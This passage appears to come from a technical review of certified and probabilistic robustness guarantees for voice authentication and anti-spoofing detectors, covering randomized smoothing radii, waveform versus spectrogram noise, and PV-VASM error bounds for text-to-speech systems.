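The certified alterations are tiny. In tests of one model on VoxCeleb recordings, Korzh and colleagues plot the share of recordings with a correct, certified answer for radii up to about 0.01. An alteration at that radius, spread evenly over three seconds of audio, changes each sample by about 0.00005, less than two steps of 16-bit audio. The budget of 0.002 in the LibriSpeech experiments is over 40 times as large. Adversarial training gives measurable protection at that budget, but no guarantee.

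Korzh and colleagues also state that their method cannot certify verification, because it needs two competing speakers and a verifier checks only one. This restriction comes from their formula, not from smoothing in general. A verifier that took a majority vote between "accept" and "reject" over noisy copies would be an ordinary two-class model, so the simpler formula would apply. With σ = 0.01 and 10,000 copies, though, the guarantee would cover a change of at most about 0.0002 to every sample of a two-second recording, less than a quarter of the attack limit in the PnP study.

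### Noise on waveforms and noise on features

Park and colleagues point out that a certificate covers only changes to the representation where the system added noise, whether that is the waveform or the mel spectrogram. A certified radius for one can't be converted into a radius for the other. Since a caller can send only sound, a bank needs a certificate for the waveform.

The experiments used spoken keywords and environmental sounds, not voice authentication. On environmental sounds with σ = 0.02, spectrogram smoothing produced a correct answer with some certified radius for 68.42% of recordings, compared with 65.53% for waveform smoothing. These percentages are not directly comparable because they describe protection against different attackers.

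The same radius can also allow larger alterations, relative to the signal, in some recordings than in others. With σ = 0.0025, the median radius was 0.007996 for both datasets. This allowed alterations 84 dB below the keywords but 91 dB below the environmental sounds, whose clips are five times as long and therefore have more total energy. At the largest noise level, the certified alterations were still 66 dB below the keywords, while the attacks on the LibriSpeech classifiers were about 30 dB below the speech.

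Routine processing can also lower certified accuracy. When Park and colleagues clipped the noisy waveform to the range from −1 to 1, the share of keywords with a correct, certified answer fell from 92.25% to 80.05%. The certificate was still valid, but it applied to the classifier with clipping included. Part of the drop probably occurred because they had scaled the recordings to a root-mean-square level of 1, so clipping truncated peaks in the speech itself.

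### Probabilistic bounds for spoofing detectors

For a spoofing detector, a certified radius does not cover new synthesisers, whose output is not a small alteration of any recording. Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, propose a different kind of bound for this problem, called PV-VASM. It limits the probability that a detector misclassifies a *randomly* transformed or generated recording. If Z is the detector's probability for the correct class, then for any negative number t

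P(Z < 1/2) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] · e^(−t/2)

PV-VASM estimates the right-hand side on each of several batches of samples, takes the largest estimate and, by default, divides it by 0.9 as a safety margin. It repeats this for many values of t and keeps the lowest bound. The method needs only the detector's outputs.

The bound can be very loose. If the detector gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on 99% of recordings and 0.1 on the other 1%, the true error rate is 1%, but the best bound is about 17%, or 19% after the division.

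Kushnir and colleagues used 300 recordings from ASVspoof 5 to test a detector built on wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST. After random low-pass filtering, 99% of the recordings had a certified error probability below 1%. The share was 61% for pitch shifts of up to six semitones and 9% for room echoes. They acknowledge that a poor result may come from a loose bound instead of a weak detector.

For text-to-speech systems, the bound covers everything a system produces from a set of texts. The bound was calculated before and after fine-tuning the detector on a tenth of the samples from each system.

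| Text-to-speech system | Error bound before | Error bound after |
|---|---|---|
| Vosk | 13.5% | 6.9% |
| Finevoice | 14.5% | 7.2% |
| ElevenLabs | 33.1% | 20.0% |
| F5-TTS | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| Silero | 50.3% | 5.8% |
| CosyVoice | 52.4% | 26.6% |

Fine-tuning lowered every bound, but only for systems whose speech was in the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, only the F5-TTS result met the study's target of at most a one-in-a-million chance that the bound is too low.

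A test with PGD is still needed alongside PV-VASM, because PV-VASM's probabilities apply to randomly drawn alterations, while an attacker can choose which alterations to use. If a detector misclassifies 1% of the random versions of a fake, an attacker who has a copy of the detector and tries 300 random versions has about a 95% chance of finding one that passes. An attacker who follows the detector's gradients may need far fewer tries, and can find alterations that random sampling would almost never produce.
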